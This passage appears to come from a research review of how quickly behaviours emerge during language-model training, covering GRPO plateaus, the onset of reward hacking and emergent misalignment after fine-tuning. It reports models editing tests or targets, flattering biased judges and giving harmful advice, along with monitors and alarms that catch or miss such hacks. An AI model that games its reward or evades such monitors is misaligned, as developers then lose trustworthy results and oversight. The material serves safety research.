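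The language models trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit multiplication never got a problem right, but when trained on three or four digits it passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When the training data included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the longer problems one after another. When the data included only three, six and nine digits, training went through a long plateau, and accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero. Six is only twice three, so a gap that counts as large in practice can be much smaller than the theorem requires. The tests ran every 25 steps, too far apart to measure how long a 20-step rise takes.

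The theorem fits the puzzle experiments only loosely. It relies on easy tasks to keep improving the model while the hard ones give no reward. Sun and colleagues trained on a single type of puzzle, and it isn't clear that any of those puzzles were easy enough to do this. Rare lucky successes are a simpler explanation for their plateau.

### What changes during the plateau

In the theorem's setting, the attention keeps improving throughout the plateau. This improvement would be visible in the probability of getting a single operation right long before it appeared in the success rate on long tasks. Measuring that probability requires checkable steps, which many tasks lack.

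Partial credit was a less reliable warning in the puzzle experiments. It rose, then levelled off hundreds of steps before the jump. It did the same on a harder set of puzzles, where the model had to add colours to the front of the tape, but full success never followed. A developer watching only partial credit could have seen much the same curve in both cases.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a network to guide a mouse to cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in many training episodes. The network first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for that corner and pick up any cheese on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Performance stayed flat for long periods, then improved quickly as the network moved from one strategy to the next. Elliott and colleagues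 measured performance as a continuous quantity and calculated it exactly, so neither pass/fail scoring nor sampling noise explains the jumps.

They also estimated the complexity of each solution, which is roughly how precisely the weights must be set to preserve its performance. The estimate averaged 28 for the first strategy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third. It stayed about constant during the first plateau and rose with performance, so it did not obviously predict the improvement. In the final phase, it gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour barely changed, which resembles the hidden changes in grokking. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports a related effect in language models, which improved measurably at mathematics and operating graphical interfaces during a training stage without rewards.

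For the puzzles, the most direct warning of the jump may be the success rate itself, if developers measure it finely enough. Sun and colleagues say only that it was below 1% during the 450 steps, which could include a fiftyfold increase from 0.01% to 0.5%. That increase would look flat on an ordinary plot. A test with four attempts at each of 100 puzzles would probably miss it too, because at a success rate of 0.1% all 400 attempts would fail about two thirds of the time. But the training program scores 38,400 rollouts every 50 steps, so it would count about 4 successes at a rate of 0.01%, 38 at 0.1% and 192 at 0.5%. A developer who plotted these counts on a logarithmic scale could see the increase well before the jump. This works only for behaviour that the scoring program already identifies, and GRPO can amplify an unwanted strategy in the same way while nobody is counting it.

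## The onset of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model learning to write code may rewrite the tests its program has to pass. GRPO reinforces this trick just as it does a correct solution, so a hack can show the same long delay followed by a quick rise.

Almost all the step counts come from experiments in which researchers planted a flaw and recorded how often the model exploited it, because developers can't count hacks they haven't noticed.

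### One rewarded word

The simplest planted flaw is a bonus for a single word. Prime Intellect ran a series of such experiments, including the runs with the word "silver". They are a training company's own experiments, published in May 2026 together with an offer of free computing time for similar work. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The reward was

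$$r = (1-w)\,v + w\,h$$

where $v$ is the score on the stated task, $h$ is 1 if the output contains the secret word and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the bonus. The prompt never mentioned the bonus.

In the "silver" runs, the model had to write short texts under rules such as using no commas. After the 20-step rise to about a half, the share of texts with the word stayed above that level. In a separate set of runs, the model only had to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word:

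| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still climbing.

### A model of the rise

These numbers allow a simple model. If a share $p$ of outputs contain the hack, its log-odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is about −4.6 at 1%, 0 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. Suppose every training step adds the same amount $k$ to the log-odds. The share then follows a logistic curve, and the time from a starting share $p_0$ to 50% is

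$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

The 10–90% width is $4.39/k$, whatever the starting share. A rarer hack should therefore start later but rise just as steeply.

For "forgotten", the logarithm is 2.47, and dividing it by 11 steps gives $k = 0.22$. For "midnight", 4.14 divided by 18 gives 0.23. The two words' starting frequencies differ fivefold, but both words give almost the same $k$ and a width of 19 or 20 steps. The "silver" run gives the same value of $k$ if its 20-step rise began at 1%. This is still weak evidence because it comes from a handful of runs.

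With this $k$, halving the starting frequency delays the hack by three steps, and a hack that starts at one in a million would reach 50% after 60 steps. The model predicts 23 steps for "ocean", 25 for "copper" and 28 for "Tuesday", but these rarer words took much longer. Between "midnight" and "ocean", each halving added about 15 steps instead of three, although Prime Intellect describes the relationship below 1% as flatter.

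The likely reason is that the training program can only reinforce a word that appears in its samples. If the batch size counts stories, a batch at the start contains "midnight" twice on average but "Tuesday" only 0.2 times, so about 82% of batches would not contain "Tuesday".

The formulas for GRPO's advantages give a rough correction. A rewarded success pushes the log-odds up by $(1-p)A_{\text{success}}$, and a penalised failure pushes them up by $-pA_{\text{failure}}$. Successes make up a share $p$ of the rollouts, so the average push is

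$$p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{success}} - A_{\text{failure}}) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.5 when half the stories contain the word but only 0.04 at the starting frequency of "Tuesday". If each step adds $c$ times this push to the log-odds, the time to 50% becomes

$$t_{50} = \frac{2(1-2p_0)}{c\,\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

The formula assumes that the training normalises rewards as GRPO does and that only the secret word makes the reward vary. With $c = 0.7$, it compares with the constant push as follows:

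| Rewarded word | Stories with the word in the first batch, on average | Predicted steps to 50%, constant push | Predicted steps to 50%, corrected push | Measured steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 10 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Midnight | 2 | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.6 | 23 | 41 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.4 | 25 | 51 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | 28 | 72 | Over 100 |

The constant push fits the common words better than the corrected push does, but not the rare ones. Under the corrected push, the width is $10.7/c$, or about 15 steps, and again doesn't depend on the starting frequency. Both versions therefore imply that a rarer word starts to rise later but rises just as quickly. Prime Intellect likewise reports that rare words followed the same kind of curve as common ones, only later.

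"Tuesday" spread more slowly than either version of the formula predicts. The corrected formula applies to large groups of rollouts, but small groups often contain no success. The word is also hard to fit into a forest story. As "Tuesday" spread, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and eight other tracked words shifted by more than 5 points, which suggests that the model was learning to tell a different kind of story. "Copper" caused almost no such shifts, since a forest story can easily include a copper key.

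The starting frequencies are also uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which suggests they came from a sample of that size. If so, "Tuesday" would have appeared in only one story, and its true frequency could easily have been several times lower. "Ocean" would have appeared in three, too many for sampling error alone to explain its delay.

### Competition from the intended task

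The onset also depends on how much the model can gain by doing the task properly. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the bonus for "silver" the same and changed only how it scored the stated rules:

| How the rules counted | Score on the rules during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All had to be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
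| Meeting any one was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the model couldn't raise its score for following the rules, either because they were too hard or because it already met them. If every rollout in a group gets the same score for the rules, only the secret word makes their rewards differ, so the whole update goes towards using it.

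Adding a rule that the hack violates can make this worse. In one run, the model also had to avoid the letter "v", which rules out "silver". This rule made it harder to score well on the stated task, and the model turned to the hidden bonus instead.

When the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, "silver" unexpectedly took off sooner, at step 41 instead of step 64. The same happened in a 3-billion-parameter model, at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. The company suspects that mentioning metals made the model more likely to use the word. But the 64-step run seems to have used the same settings as the 58-step run in the table, so differences of a few steps could be chance.

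The company also found that the hidden reward varied most within a group at about the moment "silver" passed 50%. The variance of a yes-or-no quantity is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%, so this peak follows from arithmetic and gives no advance warning.

### The same recipe, a different onset

Measuring how much the onset varies by chance takes more than one run per setting. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 runs under 33 training recipes and recorded every step. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems that had one of two loopholes. In most runs, the model could write its own version of the test function. In the other 20, it could write code that produced the right answers only for the examples shown in the prompt. The onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

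Each of eight recipes for the larger model had ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. The predictions were off by 24% on average, and by 45% for a recipe that left the most hack-prone problems until last. So a developer who measures the onset in a few runs can still make a large error in predicting it for the next few.

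The true variation is probably a little larger. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero. Most likely, none of its runs reached 50%, in which case the analysis counts the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the average error is 27%.

A higher starting rate of hacking didn't reliably mean an earlier onset. This is consistent with the log-odds model, because the starting rate sets the distance to 50%, while the recipe affects how fast the model covers it. Here the recipe often mattered more. The onset came earlier when the model generated more rollouts per problem, which gave it more chances to find the hack. Putting the easiest problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are left for the end, when few honest successes compete with the hack.

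They also built a simulator that predicts the onset before a run starts. It keeps track of the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, each relative to any other outcome, for every problem. At each simulated step:

1. The simulator draws rollouts for the scheduled problems from the current probabilities.
2. It compares each rollout's reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. It adjusts the log-odds on all problems, because rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others.

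The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model. It predicted the larger model's median onsets with an average error of 11%, or 13% excluding the recipe with zero error. These predictions were more accurate than those from five real runs. Log-odds are evidently useful for describing the spread of more realistic hacks, although a single constant $k$ isn't enough to describe it.

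Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, the onset came 97% later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings. The study focuses on the onset, but the group also plans to publish logs of every step, which would be ideal for measuring widths too.

### Flattering a biased judge

Many tasks have no automatic test, so developers use another language model as a judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known bias into this kind of scoring. One judge scored each answer on its merits, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, which was either particular words, a warm closing tone, self-praise, or a three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on each feature separately, using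 either general instructions or medical questions.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. To date the onset, Wang and colleagues required two things at once. The reward had to exceed the honest score by a set margin, on average, and a set share of the highest-scoring answers had to contain the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with shares from 15% to 30%, and took the most common result:

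| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Earliest and latest onset across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

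The windows are 4 to 142 steps long. They show how much the onset date depends on the threshold. This is related to how long the full rise takes but differs from it, because going from 15% to 30% covers only a small part of the rise.

The odds ratio in the last column compares how often good and poor answers contained the feature during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Features with low ratios caught on later, and Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding good answers does little to reinforce these features or even discourages them. This is plausible, but the two lowest ratios are both for self-praise, so something else about self-praise could explain the late onsets.

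For the rewarded words on medical questions, they also report when the share reached 20%, 40% and 60%. The log-odds model turns these readings into widths:

| Size of the bonus | Step at 20% | Step at 40% | Step at 60% | $k$ per step | Implied 10–90% width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 151 | 168 | 0.06 | 71 steps |
| 0.5 | 93 | 103 | 111 | 0.10 | 44 steps |
| 1.0 | 80 | 91 | 100 | 0.09 | 49 steps |

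For the two larger bonuses, $k$ is nearly the same from 20% to 40% as from 40% to 60%, as the model requires. With the smallest bonus, the rise slowed. Going from 20% to 60% took 29 steps with the smallest bonus and 18 to 20 with the others, although Wang and colleagues conclude that bonus size barely affects the speed of the rise.

These shares cover only answers that scored at least 0.99, which makes the feature look more common than it was. The feature earned a bonus of 0.5, so an answer with it needed an honest score of only 0.49 to qualify. The onset among all answers was therefore probably later.

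In every run that hacked except the format run, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% (presumably percentage points) within 100 steps of the onset. The format's share took about 140 steps just to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus, and the second half of that climb took longer than the first. The format was also harder to produce. When simply asked for it, the untrained model managed it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A hack that the model often fails to carry out can spread gradually even after the model has found it.

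Finding the onset afterwards can also be difficult. Wang and colleagues gave the training logs to a language-model agent without revealing the bias or the honest scores. The agent dated five of the six onsets to within 16 steps, but placed the onset of the slow format hack 82 steps late. A simpler monitor, which read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three of the six hacks.

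### Loopholes in code

A model can also learn a hack before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could cheat by editing the target or the test that checked its answer. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. About 190 of the solutions, or 1.2%, were hacks. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but several began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Hacking peaked at 80–90% in two of them. Others barely changed, and Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero.

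Models fine-tuned on 2,000 examples started hacking later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the full data set for one of the most susceptible models, its hacking stayed near zero for the whole run. These results fit the idea that the starting frequency of hacking determines the delay. The plotted curves are running averages, so they are a poor guide to how many steps the rise took.

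Reward hacking doesn't always start quickly. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, for example, Qwen models learned to hack coding problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

The closest thing to a measurement in commercial training comes from MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for Claude Sonnet 3.7. They set the onset at the point where successful hacks exceed 2% in a step, and several measures of misaligned behaviour rose from about that point. Under the log-odds model, this threshold is reached 17 steps before the 50% threshold used in *SimHack* if $k$ is 0.23, and 39 steps before it if $k$ is 0.1. No developer seems to have published the number of steps a hack took to spread in a full-scale production run.

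Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. When the models instead learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 artificial documents, only the two Olmo models learned to hack.

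Two settings clearly changed when reward hacking began. It began earlier when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weaker. Across prompts, it began earliest when the prompt asked for hacks and latest when it didn't.

Golechha and colleagues also saw several long runs in which the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to near zero, and it then learned to hack again, more robustly. No S-shaped curve describes this pattern, and they have not yet explained it. Testing the model during the collapse would have shown almost no hacking, even though it had already learned to hack.

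### Early signs

A useful warning of reward hacking has to come before hacking is common, and ideally before it starts to increase. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for one in what a model has learned about its grader. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on problems whose tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. They measured real success with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

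At each checkpoint, the model was asked whether each solution in a fixed set solved the problem, whether the grader would accept it, and what flaw might let a wrong solution pass. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The combined score is the share of known hacks on which the model scored well on all three questions.

| What passed its threshold | Step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
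| Predicting what the grader accepts | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the grader | 103 |
| Combined score (35%) | 124 |
| Sustained hacking (25% of outputs in two tests in a row) | 164 |

The real success rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share of solutions that passed the flawed tests rose to 86%.

The combined score crosses its threshold 40 steps before sustained hacking, but this lead depends heavily on the thresholds. Hacking was at 25% at step 164, at about 40% near step 180, and levelled off around 65%. A logistic curve through these readings passes 5% at about step 130. A developer who counted known hacks might therefore have noticed them only a few steps after the combined score crossed its threshold.

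Better evidence for the score comes from 200 checkpoints before the onset. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of outputs, those with a high combined score hacked in 37% of outputs 20 steps later, compared with only 5% for those with a low score. The score therefore adds information beyond the current rate of hacking. However, calculating it requires a collection of known hacks, so developers couldn't calculate it for a loophole they hadn't found.

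The model kept this knowledge after hacking stopped being rewarded. Near step 180, Beigi and colleagues began using the complete tests to reward one copy of the model. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The log-odds of hacking changed by about 0.11 per step during both the fall and the return, which would give a width of roughly 40 steps. Even after hacking becomes rare, it can therefore develop much sooner the next time a loophole appears.

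EleutherAI tried to estimate the rate of hacking while it was still too low to measure easily. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of hacks, which is not reinforcement learning, and tested the model on kinds of hack that the examples didn't include. To estimate a rare event, it used importance sampling:

1. A second copy of the model, trained to hack, writes the opening words of its reasoning.
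2. The original model continues from those words, and the researchers count how often it hacks.
3. They multiply each success by the probability that the original model would have written those words, divided by the probability that the second copy would.

Early in training, the estimates were far too low. The researchers also measured the true rate directly, from many ordinary samples:

| Step | Measured rate of hacking | Estimated rate |
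|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | Over 100% |
| 100 | 44% | Over 100% |
| 228 | 61% | Over 100% |

The method looks for hacks that begin with thoughts about hacking, but most early hacks looked accidental. At step 15, 62.5% of the successful hacks followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By step 44, this share had fallen to 17%, and the hacks looked deliberate.

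An example from Beigi and colleagues' model follows the same order. At step 40, the model used a loophole and seemed to believe its solution was correct. At step 140, it used the same loophole but acknowledged that the solution was wrong. Signs of deliberate hacking may therefore appear after the first hacks but before hacking is common.

The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first three checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which hacking later exceeded 10% from the ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on hacks, which made them easy to tell from the other six, and EleutherAI calls the test unrealistic.

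Simply measuring the rate of hacking also gave a warning. The rate rose almost fortyfold between steps 1 and 25, though it was still about 1% at step 25. Detecting this rise required a checker that could recognise hacks and roughly 10,000 outputs from the first checkpoint, two of which were hacks.

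## Changes of behaviour during fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, a model can't learn a behaviour until it appears in one of the model's own rollouts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the outputs, so updates push the model towards them from the first step. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) plots one run of each kind at OpenAI, and harmful behaviour appears in far fewer steps with supervised fine-tuning.

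In emergent misalignment, a model becomes broadly harmful after training on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

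### Low-rank adapters

Most of these experiments don't update the whole model. They use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable addition to frozen weights. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W$ alone. A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns has about 26 million entries. An adapter of rank $r = 1$ for that matrix has 10,240, and one of rank 32 has about 328,000.

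Rank-1 adapters are convenient for studying transitions because they are small enough for researchers to save often and follow through training. Turner and colleagues did this in 2025. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner's team found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes, and the adapter's path turned suddenly as the behaviour changed.

### A turn in the weights

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and then reverse it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others used the opposite order. Each phase lasted roughly 700 steps, about one pass through the data at eight examples per step.

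The researchers saved the adapter every 5 steps but tested behaviour less often. They report testing "every 25th checkpoint", which literally means every 125 steps, or about six tests per phase. If they meant every 25 steps, there were about 28 tests per phase. In each test, the model answered the eight selected questions 50 times each, and a language-model judge scored the 400 answers against the two cut-offs for alignment and coherence. If the true rate were 20%, chance would typically shift the measured rate by about 2 percentage points.

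To find turns in the path, they compared the adapter's weights at step $t$, written as a vector $v_t$, with those 5 steps earlier and 5 steps later:

$$c_t = \frac{(v_{t-5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t+5}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t-5}-v_t\rVert\;\lVert v_{t+5}-v_t\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle at $v_t$ between the way back and the way forward. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if the path turns 90°, and +1 if the path doubles back.

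$c_t$ can rise even when the underlying direction of training stays the same. Suppose that in every 5 steps the weights move a distance $d$ in a constant direction, plus a distance $\sigma$ in a random direction because of noise in the batches. With many weights, the random parts are nearly at right angles to each other and to the constant direction, so $c_t$ is about $-d^2/(d^2+\sigma^2)$. If $d$ is twice $\sigma$, that is −0.8. If the steady movement slows until $d$ equals $\sigma$, $c_t$ rises to −0.5.

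In the first phase of fine-tuning, on risky answers, $c_t$ spiked near step 200. The spike didn't correspond to the rate of misaligned answers, and no similar spike appeared in the second or third phase. Instead, $c_t$ oscillated, with swings that grew larger from phase to phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues conclude that this measure may add little information beyond behavioural tests.

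Rao and colleagues have limited evidence against a shared transition. They compare the spike from the rank-1 adapter with a plot of misalignment for the rank-32 adapter. In the second phase, behaviour improved rapidly without a spike, but this is weak evidence because the improvement came within the first 5 steps and the measure, which needs 5 steps on either side, has no value before step 5. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, adds that Rao and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance test for the measure.

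### A recovery within 40 examples

The fastest change Rao and colleagues observed was in the second phase, when 5 training steps on safe answers (40 examples) steeply reduced the rate of misaligned answers. The model then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky answers again.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers, which they had generated with GPT-4o, were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to similar lengths, the immunity disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. In their abstract, they write that the rapid realignment also "largely" disappeared, but the body of the paper supports this less clearly, since it still describes realignment soon after the correction. Nadaf reads the results as showing that realignment survives the correction but doesn't last. Rao and colleagues give no new step count to replace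 the figure of 5 steps.

The paper doesn't explain why length mattered so much. Longer answers put more tokens into every step, which could speed up learning. Length is also an easy difference for a model to learn, and a model that has learned to write long, careful answers may look aligned to a judge before much else has changed. Either way, the 5-step figure partly reflects a property of the data, and testing more often wouldn't have revealed the problem.

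The length problem affects only the answers that Rao and colleagues generated, so it doesn't undermine an earlier result from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, with four examples per step. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But in a broader set of tests, some other kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The number of steps that recovery takes therefore depends on the behaviour being measured.

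### Evidence for a real transition

Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) has the best evidence that misalignment can appear late and quickly. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with 128 examples per step, and trained a twin of each on secure code. At each checkpoint, the models completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured misalignment as the difference between the twins' average scores, which has no cut-off that could make a gradual change look sudden.

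In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the difference stayed near zero until step 8, then grew sharply, reaching about 3 points by the end. The rise therefore took at most about 32 steps, or 4,100 examples. By step 8, the model had already acquired 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code, so misalignment wasn't simply a by-product of learning the task.

The onset varied widely between models, and between runs of the same model:

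| Model | Last step without significant misalignment | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |

These steps are the last checkpoints at which a statistical test found no difference between the twins. A larger test could have detected a small difference sooner, so the true onsets may be earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein write that they saved checkpoints every 5 steps, but every step in the table is a multiple of 4, so the interval was probably 4.

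Late onset is also far from universal. Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and much earlier, after about 39% of the task on average. Medical advice is close in subject to test questions about harm, so it is harder to separate learning the task from becoming misaligned.

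Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual pattern. In most of their combinations of model and data, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the training loss as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. They also tried different learning-rate schedules, including cycles and restarts, but none gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss. The transition could still take few training steps, because in some runs the loss dropped quickly before levelling off, and a behaviour that follows such a loss smoothly would also change quickly.

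A transition may be short because the model doesn't have to learn misalignment from scratch. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for internal features that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially activating it made the original model misaligned and better at predicting the bad advice in the training data. Training can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a character that the model already represents, and the model also picks up that character's other habits.

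Before any harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf identified a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task it was being trained on. Adding them in increasing amounts to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time. If training strengthens these directions steadily, the rate of misaligned answers could stay near zero for a while and then climb steeply.

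### Internal change without a change in behaviour

Nadaf also measured how much training shifted probability from harmless answers to misaligned ones on unrelated questions. This quantity is continuous, so it can change before the model writes a misaligned answer. Nadaf used the first update to predict which questions would shift most, and the predictions correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.8. The predicted part of the shift was as large at step 20 as at step 375, so it was complete within the first 20 steps.

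Among the same models, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after 375 steps, and those trained on the same code with an educational framing did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. The first update had differed between the two kinds of training in the expected direction, but the rates of misaligned answers did not. Most of the early shift also occurred with the educational framing, so it would have been a poor warning sign.

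Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a more practical alarm in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before fine-tuning, they found internal directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far its average activity had moved along each direction. They used a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

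The alarm was tested on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using data sets that were not used to build it. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it went off at or before the checkpoint where the measured rate passed 6%. That count includes runs where both happened at the same checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much warning developers would get.

The total size of the internal movement was a poor predictor of how often a model gave misaligned answers. Two runs of the same Llama model moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the movement reached its full size by step 10, their first measurement. An internal change can thus be complete by the first measurement, while the associated behaviour is still developing or never appears.

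The same gap exists between models trained on different mixtures of data. In OpenAI's experiments, when 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only once the share of bad examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject.

### How much one step can contain

Fine-tuning can also use ordinary text instead of questions and answers, with far more of it in each step. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues described preliminary experiments of this kind at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated one set of documents claiming that Claude, Anthropic's model, always exploits flaws in its scoring when it can, and a second set claiming that it never does. The first set discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it.

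Several pretrained models were trained on one set or the other, then tested on tasks that encouraged cheating. In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. In a separate Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. One model in the series showed no increase.

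Most of the change came within the first 64 steps. It was already visible at the first checkpoint, at step 16. With the first set of documents, the hacking rate peaked at step 64. Hu and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule caused the peak, but they aren't sure.

Sixty-four steps sounds brief, but each step contained about 0.92 million tokens, as much text as seven or eight novels. The 64 steps add up to 59 million tokens. In the experiments of Rao and colleagues, a step held eight examples of at most 2,048 tokens each, so one of Anthropic's steps contained at least 56 times as much text. The table compares the amount of training behind several of these changes:

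| Change | Steps | Contents of one step | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers drop steeply, before length matching (Rao and colleagues) | Up to 5 | 8 examples | Up to 40 examples |
| Misalignment score falls to 0.1% on secure code (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI) | Up to 35 | 4 examples | Up to 140 examples |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 becomes misaligned (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Up to 32 | 128 examples | Up to 4,100 examples |
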